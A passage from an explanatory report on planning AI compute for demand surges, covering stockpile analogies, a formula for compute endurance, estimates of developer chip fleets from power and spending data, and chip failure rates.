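This makes figures recorded during a shortage hard to use later. A hospital that based its next order on 2.8 boxes a day would be planning to keep reusing respirators. In April 2021, as supplies recovered, the FDA recommended that hospitals switch from cleaned respirators back to new ones. Use per patient would then rise again, even if the disease had not changed.

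Hospitals could recalculate every morning, but a national stockpile needs an estimate before the emergency. In March 2020, US health officials said the country had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks it might need in a year of severe pandemic. At a steady rate of use, that would last less than four days. The estimate of need was based on a hypothetical pandemic, and the United States plans its mineral stocks in the same way, using a hypothetical war.

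### Minerals for an imagined war

The National Defense Stockpile holds metals and other raw materials that the United States might be unable to buy in a war. The law requires the Pentagon to base the stockpile's size on a conflict scenario like those it uses for planning and budgets. The stockpile should also allow the country to replace the necessary weapons and munitions within three years of the end of the fighting. Recent studies have assumed one year of war followed by three years of rebuilding.

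For each material, analysts calculate:

shortfall = (military demand + essential civilian demand) − (domestic supply + foreign supply still available)

Military demand includes the material needed to replace what the war destroys. FPRI estimated that replacing all 5,197 munitions fired in the first four days of the Iran war would take 18 kilograms of gallium, a metal used in radar and guidance systems. Three radars that Iran hit contained about 125 kilograms in total, so an estimate based only on munitions fired would miss most of the gallium needed.

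Analysts estimate civilian demand from an economic forecast, leaving out goods that people could do without in an emergency. On the supply side, they exclude enemy countries and reduce what they expect from others to allow for war damage, lost ships and unreliable sellers. Excluding a single country can remove most of the supply of a material. China, for example, produces 98% of the world's gallium, according to FPRI.

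Suppose the armed forces need 100 tonnes of a metal each year and essential civilian industry needs 900. Domestic mines produce 200 tonnes. Foreign suppliers normally sell the country 800, but 500 of those come from the enemy, leaving 300 tonnes of imports. The shortfall is 500 tonnes a year, or 2,000 over four years.

Each assumption can greatly change the answer. If metal from the enemy country still arrives through other countries at half the usual rate, the shortfall drops to 1,000 tonnes. If civilian industry can manage with 20% less, the shortfall is 1,280 tonnes. If the government plans for only one year, it is 500 tonnes. Planners normally have to do the calculation year by year, because a mine that opens in the fourth year cannot supply a factory in the first.

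The United States has changed its own assumptions in this way. In 1973, the Nixon administration shortened the emergency it planned for from three years to one, which turned much of the existing stockpile into surplus it could sell. The Ford administration went back to three years in 1976. The government can also respond to a shortfall without buying more for the stockpile, by looking for substitutes, paying for new production or accepting the risk.

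### Choosing a rate for an AI surge

Measured and scenario rates can differ widely, as they do for the JASSM. The United States fired about 1,100 in the Iran war, roughly a third of its stock, which implies it began with about 3,300. At the war's average of 28 a day, that stock would last 117 days. In CSIS's Taiwan wargame, the American side fired about 190 a day, and at that rate the same stock would last 17 days. The measured rate comes from a war against an enemy whose air defences soon collapsed, so it would be a poor guide to a war with China. The wargame rate is a better guide, but it depends on how CSIS set up the game.

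A developer can best handle a jump in customer use as a hospital would, by measuring how much computing each kind of customer uses, multiplying that by the number it expects, and repeating the calculation every day. Usage limits will distort the result, just as reuse distorted the burn rate for masks, so the developer should record when it tightened them. It should also count the requests it turned away. If 130,000 requests arrive each minute and a full fleet can answer only 100,000, the developer's records of completed work will show steady use of 100,000, which, like the LRASM count in the wargame, measures what was available rather than what people wanted.

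The minerals method suits a halt in chip deliveries, because a developer has little recent experience of such halts to measure. The developer has to decide which suppliers stop, for how long, and which work counts as essential. Installed chips keep working, so the calculation should cover only the chips needed for growth and for replacing failures. If a developer needs another 300,000 H100e over a year and expects 150,000 from chips already in transit and from unaffected suppliers, it is 150,000 short. A power cut also needs a scenario, but one measured in hours or days.

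For a research sprint, the developer can start by adding up the chip-hours planned for each training run. This is a scenario rate, but it is more reliable than a wargame's because no enemy decides how fast the work goes. A second scenario should include a failed run. Once the sprint is under way, the developer can replace the planned rate with measured use, but the first few days may not be representative. If engineers spend them on short tests before the main run starts, the early rate will be too low. Analysts made the opposite error in the first days of the Iran war.

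## A formula for how long compute lasts

A developer's need for computing usually grows by a percentage each month, so each month adds more to the need than the month before. A steady draw on an oil reserve, by contrast, removes the same number of barrels each day. To estimate how long the compute will last, a planner has to find the day when the need reaches the fleet's capacity.

### From headroom to days

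Headroom is usable computing capacity divided by the capacity now needed. A developer that has 500,000 working H100e and needs 400,000 has a headroom of 1.25, meaning it has 25% more capacity than it needs. If no new chips arrive, growing demand and failing chips reduce headroom. Efficiency gains raise it, because each task takes less computing. The developer runs short when headroom falls below 1.

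| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Usable capacity today | 500,000 H100e |
| D | Capacity needed today | 400,000 H100e |
| g | Growth rate of demand | 1.39 (fourfold a year) |
| a | Attrition, the share of the fleet lost per year | 0.09 (9% a year) |
| e | Rate at which efficiency gains cut the computing needed per task | 0 at first |

If the three rates stay constant, the fleet's capacity after t years is C × exp(−a × t), and the developer needs D × exp((g − e) × t). Here exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. Capacity and need are equal at the time T when

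C/D = exp((g + a − e) × T)

Taking the natural logarithm (ln), which undoes exp, and dividing by the rates gives the endurance in years:

T = ln(C/D) ÷ (g + a − e)

The rates are continuous, like interest compounded at every instant, so a planner has to convert yearly figures first. Fourfold growth a year becomes a rate of ln 4, or 1.39. A fleet that loses 9% a year keeps 91%, so *a* is −ln 0.91, or 0.09.

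In the example, ln 1.25 is 0.223. Dividing it by 1.48, the sum of growth and attrition, gives 0.15 years, or 55 days. Without attrition the answer would be 59 days, so growth in demand matters far more here than broken chips. Even a fleet twice as large as the developer needs would last only 171 days, because demand that quadruples in a year doubles in six months.

Efficiency gains can change the answer much more:

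| Efficiency gain per year | e | Endurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55 days |
| Twofold | 0.69 | 103 days |
| Threefold | 1.10 | 213 days (seven months) |
| Fourfold | 1.39 | 2.4 years |
| More than 4.4-fold | More than 1.48 | Never runs short |

In the last row, e exceeds g + a, so the computing needed falls faster than the fleet shrinks, and headroom grows even though no new chips arrive.

### Adding new deliveries

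Most developers in a surge still receive some chips. If deliveries add a constant percentage to the fleet, they enter the formula as another rate, d:

T = ln(C/D) ÷ (g + a − e − d)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Without efficiency gains, 25% headroom would last the example developer about nine months if its fleet tripled each year after losses. If the fleet quadrupled each year, it would keep up with demand indefinitely.

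No developer's computing use can grow faster than the world's supply forever, though. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their use each year while the total triples. Their share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could build computing capacity.

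Deliveries of a fixed number of chips are harder to handle, because the same number covers a shrinking share of a growing need. No simple formula gives T, but a spreadsheet can add the chips day by day. If the example developer receives 20,000 H100e a month, spread evenly, its compute lasts 80 days instead of 55.

In practice, deliveries come in batches after a lead time, the delay between ordering something and being able to use it. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks. Suppose three months of deliveries, 60,000 H100e, arrive together. If they enter service on day 30, the developer has enough compute until day 83. If they enter service on day 90, the developer has been short for 35 days by then, and demand has grown too much for the new chips to end the shortage.

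A planner can also use the formula in reverse to find the headroom needed to last through a lead time of L years:

C/D = exp((g + a − e) × L)

With no efficiency gains, a 90-day wait requires a headroom of 1.44, and a one-year wait requires 4.4. A two-year wait, the shortest time it takes to build a new chip factory, would require a fleet 19 times the developer's present need. Spare chips can therefore cover installation delays but not the time needed to build a factory.

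### Sudden jumps and dropped work

If demand doubles overnight, the example developer needs 800,000 H100e and has 500,000. Its headroom is 0.625, so its endurance is zero. The formula gives minus 116 days, which a planner should read as zero. When headroom is below 1 and efficiency gains outpace growth and attrition, the result is easy to misread because it is positive. It is then the time until the shortage ends, and endurance is still zero.

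The developer can restore some endurance through workload shedding, which means stopping or slowing less important computing. If it sheds a share s of its work, the computing it needs falls to (1 − s) × D, and the headroom rises to C ÷ ((1 − s) × D). After the overnight doubling, it would have to shed 37.5% of its work to stay within its capacity that day, and about 45% to last another 30 days.

Shedding work before a shortage begins extends endurance by the same formula. With the original 25% headroom, dropping 20% of the work raises headroom to 56% and doubles endurance from 55 days to 110. This assumes that the dropped work would have grown as fast as the rest. A developer gains less if it stops research that was not growing and keeps customers whose use is growing quickly.

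### How quickly training gets cheaper

Most of the research on e concerns training. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* defines software progress by how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by placing 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted a simple relationship:

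capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more computing, and b rises as algorithms improve. To separate the effects of computing and algorithms, the researchers estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a continuous rate of 1.77, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

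A rate of 1.77 is higher than the 1.48 in the example, so if all of the developer's work improved that fast, its fleet would never run short. But the estimate of k is based on only three families, and Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

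*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives a much higher estimate of the gain between 2023 and 2025, at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It follows the models that used the least computing to reach a capability level, and it includes the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. It measures how fast developers can catch up with a level that someone has already reached, so its estimate may suit a developer that wants to reproduce an existing model with less computing, but not one in a research sprint to build a better model.

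Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the total includes the later stages of training. A reply there noted that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models may have used more.

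If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. That is less than 2% of what the example fleet of 500,000 could do in a year. The final training run for such a model would therefore take up little of the fleet, and making it cheaper would free few chips. (Experiments and failed runs come on top.)

The disclosure supports the view that e is large, but it does not provide a yearly rate, which would require knowing how much compute the same capability took a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. This casts doubt on earlier estimates, including MIRI's, which relies on outsiders' figures for training compute. If those figures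 are overestimated by more for newer models, the true gain is larger than MIRI's estimate.

A rate measured on one kind of training may not apply to another. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods save little or nothing in small training runs but much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that uses most of its chips for small experiments would gain little from this method.

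### Cheaper serving

A better training method doesn't reduce the computing needed to serve customers with an existing model. Suppose training takes 40% of the example developer's computing, and the computing needed for the same training result falls by a factor of six each year, while serving needs as much computing per request as before. Endurance rises from 55 days to only about 95, because serving customers soon takes up the whole fleet.

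For serving, the best evidence comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. But part of the fall came from competition and part from better hardware. Neither helps a developer that has no new chips, because competition lowers prices without making chips faster, and better hardware comes only with deliveries. A planner who used a tenfold fall as e would therefore overstate e and conclude that the example fleet could never run short.

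To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year. At that rate, the example developer's compute lasts seven months.

A developer would have to keep offering the same quality of model to get the full efficiency gain. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning before answering. A developer that switches to a more demanding model during a surge could lose that gain immediately. Postponing the new model may save more chips than any software improvement.

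### Efficiency gains need chips too

Finding better algorithms also takes computing, so e may fall just when a developer most needs it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing, which means that a slowdown in one slows the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a specific version from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

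software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this rule, halving research compute while keeping the same staff slows progress by about 27%. If research takes 40% of the example developer's computing and efficiency improves threefold a year, endurance is 213 days. Halving research compute then reduces the developer's total computing needs by a fifth. With e falling as the rule predicts, endurance rises to only 241 days. If e stayed the same, endurance would double to 426 days.

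Stopping research altogether would free twice as many chips but reduce e to zero, and endurance would fall to 181 days, a month less than if the developer had not cut research at all.

This probably exaggerates the harm over short periods. Engineers can keep introducing improvements they found before research stopped, so e would not fall immediately. Greenblatt's rule also describes software progress in general, and serving may depend less on large experiments than training does. A pause in research still looks sensible for a surge of a few weeks, but it does more harm if the surge lasts most of a year.

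### When cheaper computing raises demand

Efficiency gains can also increase g. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it, because it would be cheaper to use. Whether this happens with computing depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, the number of tasks grows as fast as the computing per task shrinks, so the developer's compute lasts no longer than before.

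If a developer passes all its savings on to customers, the efficiency term in the formula changes from e to (1 − elasticity) × e. With threefold gains and an elasticity of 0.5, the example developer lasts 87 days, well short of seven months. At an elasticity of 1 it is back to 55 days, and at 1.2 the efficiency gains shorten that to 48 days.

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that the elasticity of demand for AI inference will be above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), halving the price more than doubled the number of tokens that customers used, but this result reflects the simulation's assumptions, not data from real customers. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that demand for AI rose sharply after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that cost about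 a tenth as much to run as its rivals. This single episode doesn't show how much of the rise came from the lower price and how much from the publicity, so the elasticity remains uncertain.

A developer in a surge has some control over this effect. If it keeps its prices and usage limits unchanged, customers have no new reason to use more, and it can keep most of the saving. But some of the increase in use may come from its own products. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that as tokens become cheaper, models use more of them to check and refine their answers. To prevent this, the developer would have to cap the length of reasoning as well as hold its prices.

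Planners also need to avoid counting customers' response to lower prices twice. If they measured fourfold growth while prices were falling, that growth already includes the response, so they should subtract the full e, provided prices keep falling at the same pace. If the developer stops cutting prices, demand may grow more slowly than before.

### The scarcest input

The formula treats all the chips in a fleet as interchangeable. It leaves out whether the chips have power, where they are, what type they are and whether a customer's security rules allow their use. Any of these can make compute run out sooner than calculated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that serving a model takes arithmetic, memory bandwidth and energy together, and nobody can store tokens to cover a shortage of any of them.

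Some shortages reduce C. If the example developer has enough power for only 90% of its chips, then its usable capacity is 450,000 H100e, its headroom is 1.125, and its endurance falls from 55 days to 29. Buying more chips would not help, because the developer could not power them.

Some constraints split the fleet into separate pools. Suppose a government customer allows its secret work to run only in approved data centres. These hold 21,000 H100e, and the work needs 20,000. If demand for this work also grows fourfold a year and the pool has the same attrition, it runs short after 12 days. Elsewhere, the developer had 99,000 spare H100e at the start and still has about 80,000 on that day. The same problem arises if the law requires data to stay in one country, or if a model needs more memory than older chips have. The planner should calculate T for each pool and let work move between pools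 only where the constraints allow it.

An input can also run out on a fixed date. A site that loses its grid connection and has generator fuel for two days can run for two days, whatever its headroom in chips. The endurance of the whole service is therefore the shortest of the separate estimates:

T(service) = the smallest of T(chips), T(power), T(money) and so on

This rule applies only to inputs the service cannot run without. If the developer can move the work to another site, the blackout reduces C for the whole fleet but does not end the service. If the work cannot move, the service ends after two days.

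## Counting the working chips

The endurance formula starts from the capacity a developer can use today. Developers know this number but rarely publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it from other disclosures, usually about electricity or spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives detailed public estimates for five large American developers. The estimates include all chips available to each developer at the end of 2025, including any that were idle.

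### OpenAI's fleet from its power use

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of electricity. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI corrects the last figure and then converts it into a number of chips.

| Step | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power disclosed by OpenAI | 1,900 MW | fixed |
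| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| What OpenAI meant by power | × 0.99 | × 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | × 0.90 to 1.20 |
| IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Fleet | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The third row has the widest range. IT power is the electricity that computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other building loads. A whole data centre draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much, and OpenAI did not say whether its figure was for IT power or the whole site. Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that it was IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote that figure. A whole-site figure would also mean that OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

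The conversion from megawatts to H100e depends on which chips the power was running. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, uses about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the computing capacity of an H100. One megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s. At those rates, OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would have run a fleet of 1.34 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.36 million if all were GB200s.

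OpenAI does not publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia sold that year. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s at 1,000 watts each, while OpenAI adds 100 megawatts. Epoch AI counts 60 megawatts as H100s and 40 as A100s. Chips from earlier years stay in the total because OpenAI mostly rents chips on multiyear contracts.

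The model must also allow for deployment lag, the time between when a chip is sold and when it starts running. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter as the central value. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means more of the capacity OpenAI added in 2025 came from older chips, which lowers the estimate.

Epoch AI gets the range by running the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The central estimate, 1.74 million, is the middle result, and 90% of the results fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million. The range reflects only the uncertainties that Epoch AI included in the model. For example, if cloud companies gave OpenAI their newest chips first, OpenAI had more Blackwells than Nvidia's average sales suggest, and the central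 estimate is too low.

### Checking the estimate against the bill

A developer's spending on rented computing gives another way to estimate its fleet:

fleet in H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024, for which it had no power figure. It estimated that Anthropic was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e.

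OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divided that rate by rental prices at the time to get 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. This estimate is only 6% below the power estimate, although the two methods share little data. It also supports Epoch AI's reading of the 1.9 gigawatts, since a fleet of just over 1 million would be at or below the bottom of the spending range.

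The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate is 506,000 H100e and the power estimate is 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at a particular date. A year's spending does not show how much compute the company was using at year-end, and the difference is large for a fleet that quadruples in twelve months.

Nvidia's annual report offers a rougher check. In it, Nvidia mentions an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, whose cloud purchases account for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for such disclosures, though Nvidia gave no number. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a fleet of 1.74 million would be about 13% of that total.

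### Anthropic's mixed fleet

Anthropic's fleet is harder to estimate because the power figure comes from a competitor. An OpenAI memo to investors in April 2026 put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Quartz (2026), the memo argued that OpenAI's computing gave it a structural lead, so OpenAI had a reason to choose a low number. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

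Nvidia's sales are also a poor guide to Anthropic's chip count, because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips too. Epoch AI found that Nvidia chips and TPUs provide similar computing power per megawatt, about 977 H100 equivalents (H100e), and treated them as one group. Amazon's Trainium2 provides about 754. With a little over half of the power going to Trainium2, the average is 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts yield 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

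Better information about Anthropic's electricity would improve the estimate more than a full list of its chips would. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. At the average efficiency, moving from the bottom to the top of the range for power nearly doubles it, from about 860,000 to 1.64 million.

Public information covers some of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's model implies about 820,000 at the end of 2025, which is consistent with the announcement because the Indiana campus was still growing.

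The spending data fit less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Its draft prospectus gives a slightly higher figure for computing and infrastructure, $7.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, but that raises the ratio only to 45%. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because Trainium and TPU chips are cheaper to rent. The prospectus lists four families of chips but not their shares or any figure in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so it can't confirm either explanation.

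### Whose chips they are

AI developers cannot always use all the chips their companies own. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owns the most, but most of its chips are not available to Google DeepMind, the division that develops its leading models.

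Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. The other half supports DeepMind, search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That comes to 1.58 million H100e, so using the ownership figure would overstate DeepMind's fleet about threefold.

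| Developer | Fleet at end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Chip mix and meaning of the power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's division of its chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Power figure from a competitor |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Share used to recommend posts and adverts |
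| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | How much of a new site was running |

In a surge, Google and Meta could move chips from other products to their AI divisions, though this would harm those products. OpenAI has no parent company that could supply chips this way. The ranges for Google and Meta therefore reflect choices that management could change, whereas the uncertainty about OpenAI comes mostly from facts that outsiders don't know.

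Some chips run a developer's models but are not under its control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, using chips that could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves these out of OpenAI's total. It counts the chips on which Anthropic's cloud partners serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them, although Anthropic may not be able to switch them to research. Those chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. All these chips count when estimating how long customers will get answers, but they may not count for a research sprint.

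Rental contracts can also quickly give a company the use of large numbers of another company's chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e, and part of another. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 1.1 million were available to its own AI division. To avoid counting rented chips twice, analysts adding up fleets have to subtract them from the owner's total. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) instead counts chips only under the company that operates them, not under tenants.

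### Changes during 2026

Fleets have grown so fast that 2025 figures are already a poor guide to their current size. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Newer chips also provide more computing per dollar. Epoch AI's Josh You found in November that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. In the same quarter, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equal to 2 million H100e, which is more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier.

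Converting Anthropic's new spending into chips is difficult because the price of computing has changed so much. Long-term contracts cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. Google's contract with SpaceX, which began in October 2026, costs $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If those are worth about 280,000 H100e, as Epoch AI assumes, Google is paying $4.50 per H100e-hour. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calculated that this was roughly twice the price of renting the same chips by the hour. He suggests that developers pay more because they need large, secure blocks of computing.

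$40 billion a year would rent about 3.1 million H100e at $1.45 per H100e-hour, but only 1 million at $4.50, which is fewer than Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025. Anthropic has contracts from both cheap and expensive periods, so the true number should lie between the two, but it can't be narrowed much further from spending alone.

The choice of unit also matters more than it used to. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Agents reread long records of their earlier work, so the speed and size of a chip's memory strongly affect how many agents it can serve. Under Epoch AI's model, a GB300 (a later Blackwell chip) can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, a far larger gap than the one between their peak arithmetic speeds.

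This advantage is theoretical, though. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, a GB300 running the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached only about half the speed Epoch AI's model predicted. A developer expecting a surge in agent use should measure how many agents each type of chip can serve. Outsiders can still use H100e to compare companies.

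### From sale to first day of work

Chip makers report sales when they deliver, and a delivered chip may still be in transit, in storage or in a half-finished server. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if chips took one quarter to start running, and only about 12 million if they took two.

Lags of a few months have such a large effect because the total was growing so fast. A stock of chips that triples in a year is 1.32 times as large as it was three months earlier, so about a quarter of it is less than three months old. If growth stopped, nearly all the chips would soon be in service, even with the same lag. A developer whose deliveries stop therefore still gains some capacity for a while, as the chips already delivered enter service.

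There is little evidence on the lag before chips start working. Epoch AI relies largely on installation times that CoreWeave disclosed in 2025. New designs can take longer. Many buyers of GB200 systems received them in early 2025 but could not run them for months because the racks overheated.

Applying a typical lag to every chip can also mislead. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start running immediately. If the total number of chips sold has tripled in the past year, 56% of them are running. An analyst who applied a one-year lag to every chip would conclude that only 33% were.

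Epoch AI argues that a long, industry-wide delay would eventually reduce sales, because customers would stop buying chips they couldn't install. If so, strong sales now suggest there was no severe delay recently. But sales take time to reflect a delay, and they are weaker evidence during a shortage, when customers may buy early to secure their place in the queue.

### Chips without power

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's main problem was a lack of power and of finished buildings near power sources. Without them, he said in remarks quoted in Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025), the company could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" that it could not plug in. He did not say how many. The problem remained in August 2026, when eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* described a Guardian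 report that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed. Microsoft rejected that figure, and a count of installed chips would not show how many others were in storage.

Some data center buildings also lack the power they need. Fortune (2025) described two in Santa Clara, California. Digital Realty was still trying to obtain all 48 megawatts its building needed. The other, owned by Stack Infrastructure, had four floors of empty halls four years after the company first sought planning approval. Empty halls show that a finished building adds no computing by itself. They are not evidence of idle chips, since a customer may not order chips until the power is ready.

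Chips still in boxes add nothing on the first day of a surge because they need a site that can run them. Running 100,000 GB200s would take about 209 megawatts of IT power, plus cooling and network connections. One of the 30-megawatt sites that developers were looking for in 2026 could hold fewer than 15,000 of them.

Still, a developer can sometimes use new chips without extra power by replacing old ones. Twenty megawatts can run about 13,800 H100s or 9,600 GB200s, and the GB200s provide 24,200 H100e, about 10,400 more than the H100s. But the developer loses the 13,800 H100s while it rebuilds the hall, and the new racks need liquid cooling, which many older halls lack. Replacement makes sense for a shortage that will last many months, but in a surge of a few weeks it would probably reduce capacity when the developer most needs it.

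### How often chips fail

Boxed chips can also replace chips that break. The best-known public count of failures comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes 54 days of a training run on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Most of the rest came from software, network equipment and other parts of the servers.

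If each of those 220 faults had removed a different chip for good, the cluster would have lost 1.34% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Analysts often use this figure for attrition. It is probably too high for permanent losses, because some chips work again after a restart or repair and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. But 54 days is too short a period to show whether chips fail more often as they age.

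*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of records from two of Meta's older research clusters, which had about 24,000 A100s between them. The mean time to failure for a job using 1,024 chips was 7.9 hours. Training usually spreads one calculation over all the chips in a job, so a single fault can stop the whole job. In inference, a fault normally stops only the copy of the model running on the affected server.

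A more recent study, Cui and colleagues' *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), analysed 2.5 years of errors on 1,056 A100s and H100s at the University of Illinois. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an older A100, but the H100's other critical hardware was more reliable. From simulations of larger systems, Cui and colleagues concluded that operators need about 5% extra capacity to cope with failures.

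Operators have also become better at recovering from faults. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, reported in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) that a three-month training job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time on useful work. Better recovery reduces the computing lost to each fault, but not how often chips break. Few failure counts for large Blackwell clusters are public, so a planner who uses 9% for a fleet of new chips is relying on one run on an older type.

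### How long spare parts last

For spare parts, a developer can use days of cover almost as an oil planner would. Suppose it runs 100,000 chips, 9% of them fail each year, and it replaces each failed chip at once:

failures per day = 100,000 × 0.09 ÷ 365 = 24.7

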